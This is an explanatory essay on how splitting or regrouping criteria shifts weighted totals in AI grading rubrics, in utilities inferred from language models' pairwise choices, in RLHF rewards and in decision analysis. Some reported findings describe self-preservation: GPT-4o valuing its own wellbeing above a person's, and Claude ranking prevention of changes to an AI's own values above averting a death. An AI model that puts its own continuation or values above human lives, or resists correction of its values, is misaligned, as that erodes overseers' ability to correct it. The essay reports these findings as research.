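MBABench-2.0, a benchmark in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch, sets the weight of each category before dividing it among that category's criteria. The benchmark, described in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), has 129 criteria in 12 categories. The 36 formatting criteria share 9.5 percent of the score, and the three accuracy criteria share 19 percent. If every criterion had the same weight, formatting would make up 28 percent of the score and accuracy 2 percent. Formatting would count 12 times as much as accuracy, although the benchmark's finance experts wanted it to count half as much.

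Within a category, each criterion gets

weight = category total × base weight / sum of the category's base weights

The experts rated every criterion at one of four levels of importance, with base weights of 12, 5, 2 and 1. The base weight is cut by 65 percent for nine criteria that an agent can largely satisfy by keeping what is already in the input file. If a criterion does not apply to a task, its weight goes to the other criteria in its category. Adding or removing formatting criteria therefore never changes the weight of accuracy.

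Splitting a criterion can change the weights within a category even when the category's share of the score is fixed. The assumptions category has 7 percent of the score and seven criteria. One of them requires a single labelled date to control the whole timeline. Its base weight is 5 out of a total of 11.9, so it gets 2.94 percent of the score. If an author split it into three criteria with a base weight of 5 each, the three together would get 15/21.9 of the category, or 4.79 percent of the score. The other six criteria would fall from 4.06 to 2.21 percent in total. If the author moved the three parts down a level, to a base weight of 2 each, they would get 3.26 percent together, which is closer to the original 2.94. An exact match needs a base weight of 5/3 each, which the scale does not offer.

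Fixed totals also don't correct the benchmark's main result, the pass rate. To pass, a spreadsheet must have correct final calculations and violate no more than a set number of criteria at each level of importance. For the level that includes the date requirement, the limit is two. A spreadsheet without a controlling date currently violates one criterion. If the rubric had three criteria for this requirement, the spreadsheet would violate all three and fail, although its score might hardly change.

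Someone also has to choose the categories and their totals. Poeltl and colleagues acknowledge that their experts set these numbers by judgment. If the experts had been given formatting as two categories, "layout" and "number formats", they might have assigned the two more than 9.5 percent combined. The weights people give to main headings depend in this way on how the headings are drawn up.

### Repetition and redundancy

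Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, deliberately remove very few of the criteria that repeat each other, although removing them might seem to fix most of these problems. A model writes criteria in five roles, as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. In each role, it gives its criteria weights from 1 to 3. A program then pools the lists and deletes a criterion only if its text exactly matches an earlier one. The researchers argue that when several roles independently produce similar criteria, this agreement can be a sign of importance, and merging the criteria would discard it.

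In one set of experiments, scores became less accurate when a model merged similar criteria. For three Qwen2.5 models, accuracy fell by 5.0 to 6.5 percentage points on one benchmark and by 8.0 to 13.2 on another. However, the merging model also removed criteria that conflicted with each other, so the losses could come from removing useful criteria rather than from removing repetition.

Agreement between roles is some reason to give a requirement more weight. If a doctor and a patient both insist on a warning about side effects, the warning probably matters. But the same model plays all five roles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five people. The deletion rule also fits the argument badly. A requirement counts twice if two roles word it differently, but if they word it identically, the program keeps one copy with its original weight, and the agreement has no effect.

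Fu and colleagues print a rubric for a question that calls for an analysis of every company listed on the NASDAQ. One criterion gives 3 points for acknowledging that covering every company is impractical and setting limits, and another gives 3 points for acknowledging that the request is too broad or infeasible. The rubric has 25 points in total, so an answer can earn 24 percent of the score largely by making one observation. With a single criterion for that observation, the share would be 3 out of 22, or 14 percent. If agreement between roles deserves extra weight, the program could merge the criteria and set the weight by the number of roles that raised the point. The bonus would then be visible, and repeated criteria from the same role would not increase it.

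RRD, as Yang and colleagues describe it, instead checks which criteria a sample of answers satisfies and gives less weight to criteria that tend to be satisfied together. It can therefore reduce the weight of three paraphrases without analyzing their meaning. It is less suited to cases where one criterion has been split into several. Answers may cover water quality without covering wildlife, or the reverse, so those two criteria may be uncorrelated and keep their full weights. RRD may also wrongly reduce the weight of criteria for separate needs that good answers tend to meet together, such as the right diagnosis and the right dose.

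Aich and colleagues propose treating a criterion as redundant if removing it would change only how points are distributed, not what the rubric evaluates. By this test, "clear writing" and "writing is easy to understand" are redundant with each other. But a criterion is not redundant merely because another one depends on it. For example, a program has to compile before it can pass its tests, but compiling and passing the tests are separate checks.

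This rule correctly separates a prerequisite from a duplicate, but it doesn't determine the weights. Suppose compiling is worth 5 points and passing the tests 10. A program that doesn't compile loses all 15 points. If the user only wants a working program, compiling is valuable only as a means to that end, like the wetland that the town wants for flood protection. The 5 points should then reflect only how much the user would prefer a program that compiles to one that doesn't when neither passes any tests. The user may well prefer the one that compiles, since it is probably easier to fix.

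Aich and colleagues also show that a program can detect some repetition. They introduced eight kinds of fault into clean rubrics, one at a time. A measure based on pairs of very similar criteria responded to only one of them, added paraphrases. The parts of a properly split criterion differ from each other, so this measure would probably miss them.

Merging criteria can also make quality checks misleading. When Aich and colleagues merged criteria into compound ones, average relevance rose because each compound criterion covered more of the task. But the rubric became worse, because a judge could no longer give credit for meeting only part of a compound criterion. An author who tries to improve a rubric by maximising average relevance would therefore tend to write fewer, broader criteria.

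### Why accuracy is a poor test

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found that the method of combining scores hardly mattered. They held the criteria and the judge's decisions fixed and varied only the weights. In the flat version, a model rated the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5, and the program divided each rating by the sum of all the ratings. In the hierarchical version, the program combined the criteria under headings. They also tried RRD's weights with both versions. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer got the higher score.

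| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 73.2 | 73.0 |
| Hierarchy | 72.6 | 71.3 |
| Flat list, RRD weights | 72.2 | 73.3 |
| Hierarchy, RRD weights | 72.5 | 71.3 |

No alternative was consistently better than the flat list, and the hierarchy was slightly worse with both judges. This may not conflict with the gains from weighting in the previous set of benchmarks, because Yang and colleagues compared their method with equal weights, whereas the flat list already had importance ratings. RRD's advantage over equal weights was also small in their results, at about 1 to 3 points.

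These results provide little evidence about split invariance, because each benchmark uses only one version of each rubric. Two versions can be equally accurate and still pick different winners in many pairs. Suppose a rubric picks the better answer in 73 of 100 pairs, and a version with one criterion split also picks it in 73. Both versions could be right on the same 73 pairs, or they could both be right on only 46, with each right on a different 27 of the remaining 54. In the second case, the split would reverse the winner in 54 pairs without changing the accuracy.

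A scoring method can be split invariant and still be useless. For example, splitting a criterion doesn't change the scores from a program that ignores the rubric and gives the longest answer the highest score.

Accuracy is insensitive to weights for another reason. If one answer satisfies every criterion that the other does and at least one more, it wins under any set of positive weights. The weights matter only when each answer satisfies something that the other does not. A benchmark with few such pairs will show little difference between good weights and bad ones, even if the differences are large for the pairs it lacks. (For the same reason, an analyst can sometimes reach a decision that holds under many different weightings.)

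Preference labels do not show how much each topic should count. If someone prefers an answer with accurate facts and poor formatting, we learn only that the facts mattered more in that pair. A rubric that gives facts 60 percent of the weight would predict the same choice as one that gives them 90 percent.

### A test that nobody seems to have published

No published experiment seems to have measured whether a language model gives a category more total weight when it is split. People do this in experiments, and the methods above give reasons to expect it from models. When a model rates criteria one by one from 1 to 5, it may have no reason to rate a part lower than the whole. Suppose three criteria are each rated 5, so each has a third of the total weight. Even if the model splits one of them into three parts and rates each part only 4, that topic's share rises to 12/22, or 55 percent. The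 scale can also make it impossible to keep a criterion's weight the same. If a criterion rated 2 is split into three, the ratings of its parts add up to at least 3.

But the bias is not certain. A model that sees the full list may recognise that three entries belong together and divide the weight among them, as some students in the lake and river experiment seem to have done.

Much of the material for a test already exists. Qian and colleagues took 1,500 tasks with criteria written by experts and grouped related criteria under headings by hand. An experimenter could use a heading as the whole category and the criteria beneath it as the parts, after checking that the parts do not overlap and that nothing is missing. The model would then assign weights to four versions of each rubric:

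- the whole category under its short name
- the whole category as one entry that names all its parts
- the parts as separate entries
- the first version again, with the entries in a different order

The second version separates the effect of unpacking an entry (naming its parts) from the effect of splitting it. If the weight rises once the entry names its parts, the model may have overlooked some of them when given only the short name, and the higher weight may be the better one. A further rise when the parts become separate entries would be evidence of splitting bias. The reordered list shows how much the weights vary when nothing relevant has changed.

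Each version should go to the model in a new conversation so that the model cannot copy its earlier weights. The instructions should state what an answer would gain by satisfying each entry, since satisfying one part of a category improves an answer less than satisfying the whole category. The experimenter would also need to ask for the weights in several ways, because a result from a 1-to-5 rating may not hold when the model distributes 100 points or compares entries in pairs.

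Varying the number of parts would help explain any bias. The equal-shares formula for human weights predicts the following totals for a category that starts as one of three equally important entries, where k is the strength of the pull towards equal shares.

| Number of parts | No pull (k = 0) | Partial pull (k = 0.5) | Equal weights (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
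| 5 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

Totals that rise and level off in this way would suggest that the model starts from equal shares and adjusts too little. If some totals fell below 0.33 instead, the model might be ranking the entries and turning the ranks into numbers.

Stated weights may not describe how a model judges complete answers, so the experiment needs a second part. The model would see a rubric without weights and choose the better of two answers, and the experimenter would infer the weights from many such choices, as Weber and colleagues did with people. Each answer should satisfy all parts of the split category or none, because partial credit could change the result even if the weights stayed the same. For anyone who relies on rubric scores, the most useful result would be how often the split changes the winner of a pair, compared with how often reordering the list does.

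## Near-duplicate outcomes in values inferred from pairwise choices

A researcher can also study a model's values without asking for weights or adding anything up. The researcher asks the model which of two whole outcomes it prefers, and repeats this for many pairs. A formula then assigns each outcome a number, its utility, so that the numbers fit the choices as closely as possible. UtilityBench ranked wrong answers by harm in a similar way. Because nobody divides the outcomes into categories, no part of an outcome can gain extra weight. But someone still has to write the list of outcomes, and it may include several near-duplicates.

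### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent. Each prompt offered two outcomes, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments, the researchers repeated each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the outcomes, so a model that always answered "A" was recorded as choosing each outcome 50 percent of the time, which counts as indifference.

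The formula treats an outcome's utility as a number that varies from one choice to the next, with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a difference of zero into 50 percent. Suppose the river restoration has an average utility of 1.0, the clinic has 0.5, and both have a spread of 0.5. The model then picks the restoration about 76 percent of the time.

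Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so after a random start, the program favours new pairs whose utilities look close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons. This is a good way to rank different outcomes. But an outcome and a reworded copy of it have almost the same utility, so the program is likely to waste questions comparing them.

The larger the language model, the better the formula predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If choices followed the formula exactly, a reworded copy of an outcome would get the same utility as the original, and the differences between the other utilities would not change. When choices depart from the formula, the fitted utilities are a compromise among all the comparisons, and adding a copy gives some comparisons more influence.

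### Exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues also asked about different amounts of the same good, such as lives saved in a particular country. For each good they fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the amount. An exchange rate is the amount of one good that has the same utility as a given amount of another. On this measure, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

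The logarithm makes these rates sensitive to small changes in utility. If a is 0.5 for both curves, a rate of ten to one corresponds to a utility difference of 1.15. Halving that difference reduces the rate to about three to one.

The choice of goods affects the average of their rates. In some analyses, Mazeika and colleagues took the geometric mean of several goods' rates. If two goods have rates of 1 and 10, the mean is 3.2. Adding a near-copy of the second good raises the mean to 4.6.

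Adding fitted utilities would bring back the problems of an additive total. If the utility of saving N lives is 0.5 ln N + 1, saving ten lives has a utility of about 2.2 as a single outcome, but ten outcomes of one life each have a combined utility of 10. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every utility leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Adding 3 to every utility would raise the total by 15 for a project with five listed effects and by 6 for a project with two.

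### The same outcomes in different writing tasks

Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities changed little when they translated the prompts, introduced typing errors or relabelled the options. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task in which models made their choices. Five models compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. Each model made 122,500 choices and could reason briefly before each one.

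The overall ranking of outcomes changed little between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 across pairs of contexts, but 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it had no stated task.

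Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two fitted utilities, so their figures are not directly comparable with the ten-to-one rate above. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Chance alone would produce some gap between the largest and smallest of five estimates. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

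The ratio of the utility of a human life to that of a large sum of money varied by a factor of 1.89, which Trhlik and colleagues describe as the monetary equivalent of a life nearly doubling. That reading is doubtful because the ratio compares utilities, not amounts of money. If utility grows with the logarithm of money, doubling the utility can take far more than twice the money.

Still, the changes reflect more than noise from wording. In a related experiment on how models rank countries, changing the task significantly altered Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 22 of 60 tests, compared with 3 of 30 for paraphrasing the question and 8 of 150 for changing the randomness of the model's output. An analyst who wants utilities for judging policies should therefore collect them in the setting where the model will judge policies.

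### How the list affects these results

The correlation of 0.96 is partly due to the choice of outcomes. The list includes nuclear war and receiving one dollar, and any model that orders such extremes correctly will get a high correlation. Within the human life domain, the correlation averaged 0.88, and 0.71 for the two contexts that disagreed most.

That domain also contains many near-duplicates. Its 14 outcomes, out of 50 in total, are one death averted and one life-year added in each of seven regions. Outcomes this similar may have utilities so close that a small change moves one past several others. The same models might have shown fewer changes in rank if the list had included only one region.

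How results are averaged also matters. The table shows the percentage of comparisons between contexts in which an outcome's rank changed significantly. The last row averages the rounded figures above it, giving each domain equal weight.

| Domain | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Human life | 38 | 34 |
| Money | 51 | 17 |
| Animals | 41 | 58 |
| AI agency | 13 | 38 |
| The model itself | 12 | 22 |
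| World events | 10 | 0 |
| Average, every outcome equal | 33.0 | 29.4 |
| Average, every domain equal | 27.5 | 28.2 |

Trhlik and colleagues call Claude the most context-sensitive model. Claude ranks first when every outcome counts equally, partly because 11 of the 50 outcomes are about money, the domain where Claude was least stable. Qwen is slightly more context-sensitive than Claude if each domain is given the same weight.

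A ratio of utilities also needs a zero point, and one way to set it is to subtract the list's average utility from each outcome's. Suppose the town's list has four outcomes: no change (0), a clinic (2), a restored river (3) and a flood (−5). They average zero, so the river is worth 1.5 times as much as the clinic. If someone adds a second description of the flood, also at −5, the average falls to −1. Subtracting it raises the clinic to 3 and the river to 4, and the ratio drops to 1.33. Trhlik and colleagues avoid this by fixing "no change" at zero in every context, which keeps the ratio at 1.5. Even then, ratios become huge when the outcome in the denominator is worth almost the same as no change.

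Adding an option to a question can also change how strongly a model appears to prefer one of the others. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. Sometimes they added a third investment that was worse than both of the others on both counts. If a model prefers A to B at odds of three to one, adding this third option should not change those odds. In practice it could, although the order of A and B stayed fairly stable. Mazeika and colleagues avoided this effect by showing only two outcomes at a time.

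### One level of a value hierarchy

Researchers who study broader values must also choose how finely to divide them. For *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), Chen, Choi and colleagues collected 5,728 two-option dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, such as fulfilment for moving to a city and stability for staying in a small town. This produced 2,288 values, which they grouped into 175 clusters, then 33, and finally 4: Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection.

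Three language models then chose an option in every dilemma. Chen and colleagues scored the models' preferences only at the top level. A value's score is the unweighted average of its win rates against the other three values. Benevolence & Connection scored lowest in all three models, and Exploration & Growth scored significantly higher.

Scoring values at the top level hides some conflicts. Among the 33 values, security versus stability is the fourth most common conflict in the forum r/AskWomenAdvice. Both seem to belong under Security & Stability, and the top-level scores exclude dilemmas between two values under the same heading.

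The level also determines how many other values each value is compared with. In this invented example, the second average splits Connection into care and loyalty, and each loses to the other values as often as Connection did.

| | Growth | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against Connection | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Wins against Security | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Wins against each other | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average over three rivals | 0.567 | 0.577 |
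| Average over four rivals, Connection split | 0.600 | 0.570 |

Achievement leads before the split and Growth leads after it, although no choices have changed. Growth benefits because it does best against the value that now counts twice. In the actual study, Growth and Achievement did not differ significantly in any model, so a different level of detail in the categories could easily reverse their order. Connection would probably stay last if it were split, since each half would still lose to the other values.

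### When a copy changes the reward

Scoring options by their average success against all rivals resembles a voting rule called the Borda count, and a similar calculation is hidden in a common way of training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers, and a program uses their choices to fit a reward, a number for each answer. The usual formula is

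P(x over y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y))

where r(x) is the reward of answer x. The standard estimator picks the rewards that make the observed choices most likely, with a penalty on large rewards. This penalty is called regularisation.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that near-duplicate answers, which they call approximate clones, can change how answers are ranked. When people disagree, usually no single set of rewards can reproduce their choices. The standard estimator then ranks the answers by their average win rate, and that average depends on which other answers are in the data.

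In the example, 40 percent of people like A best and C least, 30 percent like C best and B least, and 30 percent like B best and A least. The table shows how often the option in each row beats the option in each column. Each total includes 0.50 for the option compared with itself.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total | Total with a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
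| B | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

A has the highest reward on the original list. Adding an exact copy of C changes nobody's preferences, but it gives B the highest reward because B beats C more often than A does.

Procaccia and colleagues call an estimator robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance, there is a distance such that adding an option within that distance of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than the tolerance. The two near-copies must also get rewards within that tolerance of each other. They prove that the standard estimator fails this test, with the copy of C as the counterexample.

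Their alternative places all possible answers in a space where similar answers lie close together. It weights each option by the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other option in the data. The estimator multiplies each comparison by the weights of both options and also weights the penalty on large rewards.

Suppose A, B and C start with a weight of one third each. C and its copy then split C's weight, so each gets one sixth. The weighted winning rates are 0.53 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.47 for C, before and after the copy is added.

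Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted estimator is robust in general, under two assumptions. The data must contain enough comparisons of every pair of answers for the observed winning rates to match the true ones, and each person's reward must change only gradually as an answer changes.

They also had GPT-4o-mini write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model then played three types of annotator with different interests and compared the descriptions. A second dataset added a fourth topic, restaurants, which is nearly the same as food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. With the standard estimator, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had it in the second. With the weighted estimator, the averages barely changed.

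The experiment shows that the effect can occur with real text, but not how often it does. The researchers set up the conditions for a reversal by giving the three types of annotator the same pattern of likes and dislikes as the people in the A, B and C example. They acknowledge that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not fall into such distinct topics.

A robust reward also does not measure average value. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover people's average reward from pairwise choices, however many choices it has. Suppose people choose a clinic over a river restoration one time in three. The same data could arise if everyone mildly prefers the river, or if half the people strongly prefer the river and the other half mildly prefer the clinic. The river's average advantage could be almost three times as large in the second case.

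### Weights that change gradually

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that the weights in this method can change abruptly. In an example that Procaccia and colleagues use to explain their weights, three options sit at corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. When a near-copy is added a short distance along the edge, the copy gets 0.395 and the original falls to 0.025. Together they have about the same weight as the original had alone, which is enough for fitting rewards, but two very similar options now have very different weights. If they moved closer until they coincided, they would suddenly have to share the weight equally.

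Berriaud and Wattenhofer want weights for any list whose entries have a known distance from each other. They require five properties:

- Every entry gets some weight.
- Entries in symmetrical positions get equal weights.
- Entries that are close together get similar weights.
- Moving the entries slightly changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy hardly affects the weights of entries far from it.

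Their solution draws a circle of the same radius around every entry. Every point inside a circle counts the same, and the method splits each point equally among all the entries whose circles contain it. An entry's weight is its share of the total.

The table applies this to three entries on a line, with a radius of 1. Health is far from the others, and the distance between water quality and wildlife varies.

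| Distance between water quality and wildlife | Their combined weight | Weight of health |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 or more | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The discount shrinks gradually as two entries move apart, so a small error in the distance between them causes only a small error in the weights. The user still has to choose the radius, which is the distance at which two entries count as fully separate.

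A stricter property, closer to split invariance, would require near-copies to always have the same total weight as the entry they copy. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this conflicts with treating similar entries alike. Suppose one entry stands alone and three others form a tight group. If the three are equally spaced, symmetry gives each of them 1/6. But if two of them almost coincide, those two would count as copies of one entry and get 1/8 each, while the third would get 1/4. These weights are unfair because all three entries are still very close together.

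Berriaud and Wattenhofer give up the stricter property, so a copy can reduce the weight of nearby outcomes. If water quality and wildlife are very close together and someone adds a copy of water quality, the two versions of water quality together get about two thirds of the group's weight. This reduces wildlife's share but not health's.

The main proposed use is in benchmarks that combine a model's results on several tasks. Suppose model X scores 0.9 on language and 0.5 on mathematics, and model Y scores 0.6 and 0.7. X leads by 0.70 to 0.65. If the benchmark's designers add a second, nearly identical mathematics task, the plain averages become 0.63 and 0.67, and Y leads. Giving the two mathematics tasks a combined weight of one half restores the original averages. With this weighting, the designers could add tasks without checking each one for overlap. The same weighting method could discount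 duplicate criteria in a rubric.

Calculating the weights exactly may be impractical for long lists, because the number of regions where circles overlap can double with each added entry. Berriaud and Wattenhofer instead estimate the weights by sampling random points.

### Similar wording and shared value

Both methods need a measure of similarity. In the Paris experiment, Procaccia and colleagues used embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings tend to lie close together. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance measure to the user.

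Embeddings can be good at grouping texts by topic. Chen and colleagues used them to build their hierarchy, and two of the researchers sorted a sample of the values by hand. Where the two agreed, the clusters matched their choice 96.7 percent of the time. But two texts on the same topic can have opposite values. "The embankment holds" and "the embankment barely holds" differ by one word, yet the difference may be large to people living below it. If such outcomes are measured as near-duplicates, the assumption that value changes gradually fails, and so does the guarantee that depends on it. Related outcomes can also be measured as unrelated, because no measure of wording can show that a wetland causes lower floods.

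Even a perfect measure of similarity would not make these weights suitable for every total. When a program fits a reward, it compares entries with each other, so a second copy of an entry adds almost no information. But similar entries in a total of a policy's benefits can be separate benefits to different people, such as fewer wrong diagnoses in children and in adults, and each should count.

In voting theory, candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. This definition does not depend on wording, but applying it requires each voter's full ranking, which pairwise data from many annotators do not provide. Even with full rankings, an analyst could not use it to decide which values to add together. Suppose a town can protect either the upper street or the lower street from floods, and every resident ranks the two projects next to each other. The projects are clones in a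 vote on which one to fund, but the total for a project that protects both streets should include each street's full benefit.

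## Building and testing a total that survives a change of categories

The known remedies can be combined into one procedure for building a total and testing whether it depends on the choice of outcome categories. Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole procedure, and some steps have stronger evidence than others.

| Step | Tests on people | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace causes and keep final outcomes | Some, with mixed results | None known |
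| 2. Remove overlaps | Tried on two past decisions | None known |
| 3. Weight by trade-offs between stated ranges | Yes, reduces the error but doesn't remove it | None known |
| 4. Fix a heading's weight before dividing it | Yes, but it brings a bias of its own | In use, but not tested for split invariance |
| 5. Regroup the same effects and compare | Yes, for weights | For probabilities and grading, not for value totals |
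| 6. Compare the sum with a direct judgment | Yes, for weights | For accuracy in grading |
| 7. Give a verdict only if all acceptable weightings agree | Yes, on people's ratings | Yes, on comparisons of answers |

### Cleaning the list

Suppose the town asks an AI model to compare the river restoration with the clinic, and the model returns six outcome categories.

| | River restoration | Clinic |
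|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Wetland area | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Water quality | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Wildlife | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Flood protection | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Cost | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The analyst starts by drawing arrows from causes to effects. Wetland reduces floods, cleans the water and shelters wildlife. The residents would not pay for more wetland if those three outcomes stayed the same, so the analyst deletes wetland from the list of outcomes, and the restoration's lead shrinks to 0.70 against 0.44. Leaving a means on the list can distort the weights as well as double-count a benefit. Marttunen and colleagues cite an experiment on pollution control in which people gave emissions too much weight relative to the illness they cause.

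The analyst next removes double counting. The model counted the return of fish under both water quality and wildlife, so the analyst counts it only under wildlife. This lowers the restoration's water quality score to 0.9 and its total to 0.68.

When there are many options, correlations between category scores can show which pairs of categories to examine. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues give three explanations for a strong positive correlation. The categories may overlap, like a lake's ecological quality and its water quality. One may be a means to the other, as reducing phosphorus is a means to reducing the growth of algae. Or they may share a cause, such as badly repaired sewers that both pollute groundwater and break. Pollution and breakages are separate harms, so both stay on the list.

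The restoration still leads by 0.68 to 0.44, because three of the five remaining entries describe the environment.

### Weights over stated ranges

The analyst now groups those three entries under one heading and states both ends of every scale. Health runs from 0 to 1,000 hospital admissions avoided over ten years, environment from the river's present state to full recovery, and cost from £10 million to nothing. The residents value the change in health most and give it 100 points. They give environment 60 and cost 40. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the clinic now leads by 0.65 to 0.53.

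A trade-off question can check these weights. Saving £10 million has a weight of 0.2 and avoiding 1,000 admissions has 0.5, so the residents should be indifferent between saving £10 million and avoiding 400 admissions. If they would give up the £10 million only to avoid 600 admissions, their answers conflict and need reconsidering. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, most decision analysts use swing weights first and then check them with a few trade-offs.

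These questions are necessary because people adjust their weights too little when a range changes. The 1993 experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found this using an index that is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that the index ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. In the 1995 experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, it was 0.12 for plain importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. Asking people to compare specific changes therefore helps a great deal, but no method produced full adjustment.

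An index of 0.62 can still lead to a bad decision. In Monat's example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive car is better than the cheapest on fuel economy, performance and style, and few people would give all that up to save $200. But if the price scale runs only from $15,900 to $16,100, the cheapest car gets 10 out of 10 for price and the most expensive gets 0. With fully adjusted weights, the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With Monat's weights for an index of 0.62, the cheapest car wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

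The same problem occurs in real decisions. Marttunen and colleagues cite a wind farm case in which one participant gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a 1-to-10 scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs.

Monat proposes setting the ends of each scale from the decision maker's wider experience, not from the options at hand, and then using ordinary importance weights. But in the 1993 experiments, weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than the others. The town can still use part of the proposal. If someone suggests a third project costing £20 million, the analyst can keep the £10 million scale and give the new project a cost score of −1 without adjusting any weights.

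To test a language model's weights for this error, the analyst can halve the range of one category in a new conversation. If the cost range shrinks from £10 million to £5 million, the weight of cost should halve relative to the other weights. If the model gives the same weights again, it is rating the importance of cost in the abstract, without accounting for the range.

### Fixing a heading's weight before dividing it

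Environment now has a weight of 0.3. The residents split this among water quality, wildlife and flood protection, perhaps at 0.1 each, and the totals stay at 0.53 and 0.65. MBABench-2.0 fixes category totals the same way for spreadsheets.

The total can still depend on the choice of headings. Suppose the town makes flood protection a fourth heading, and the residents' true weights are 0.5 for health, 0.2 for the rest of the environment, 0.1 for floods and 0.2 for cost. If their answers fall halfway between these weights and equal shares, they report 0.375, 0.225, 0.175 and 0.225. The restoration then beats the clinic by 0.578 to 0.575. With three headings and the same bias towards equal shares, the clinic wins by 0.63 to 0.53.

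The best available check is to ask about trade-offs across headings. If flood protection has a weight of 0.1, full protection should be worth as much as avoiding 200 admissions, and the analyst can ask about this exchange without mentioning headings. Because separately valued parts tend to add up to more than the whole, the analyst should state in the question that the river's water and wildlife have already recovered. Jacobi and Hobbs's correction is an alternative when residents can weight the list twice.

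Such checks matter most when the headings have different numbers of categories, since a category can get the largest weight simply because it shares its heading with few others. In the real decisions collected by Marttunen and colleagues, 20 weight profiles had their heaviest category under a heading that was not the heaviest. In 17 of the 20, that category was under the heading with the fewest categories.

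Fixed totals also create a new way to manipulate the result. Marttunen and colleagues note that stakeholders want to include objectives that favour the option they prefer. Under fixed totals, supporters of the restoration gain nothing by adding more environmental entries, but its opponents can gain by adding one that neither project affects, such as "air quality". If air quality gets a third of the heading's weight, only 0.2 is left for the environmental outcomes on which the projects differ, and the clinic's lead grows from 0.12 to 0.19.

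Stated ranges prevent this if people use them properly, because a category whose best and worst levels are the same should have a weight of zero. One list for a Swiss wastewater decision included such a category, groundwater contamination from structures that let rainwater soak into the ground, where the worst and best alternatives both scored 1. The analyst should remove such categories before dividing a heading's weight.

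### Regrouping the same effects

The next step is an audit, in which the analyst gives the model the same facts several times, each time in a new conversation and with a different taxonomy that covers the same effects. The table shows what would happen with a model that weights every entry equally. It uses the scores from the cleaned list, and each part of a split category keeps that category's score.

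| Taxonomy | River restoration | Clinic | Restoration's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three whole categories | 0.53 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| Environment in two parts | 0.63 | 0.50 | +0.13 |
| Environment in three parts | 0.68 | 0.44 | +0.24 |
| Health in three parts | 0.48 | 0.72 | −0.24 |
| Cost in two parts | 0.48 | 0.63 | −0.15 |

The restoration's total has a spread of 0.20 and the clinic's 0.28. The difference between the two totals, which ranges from −0.24 to +0.24, is more informative because the decision doesn't change if both totals rise by the same amount. The winner differs in six of the ten pairs that the five taxonomies make, so the share of reversed rankings is 60 percent.

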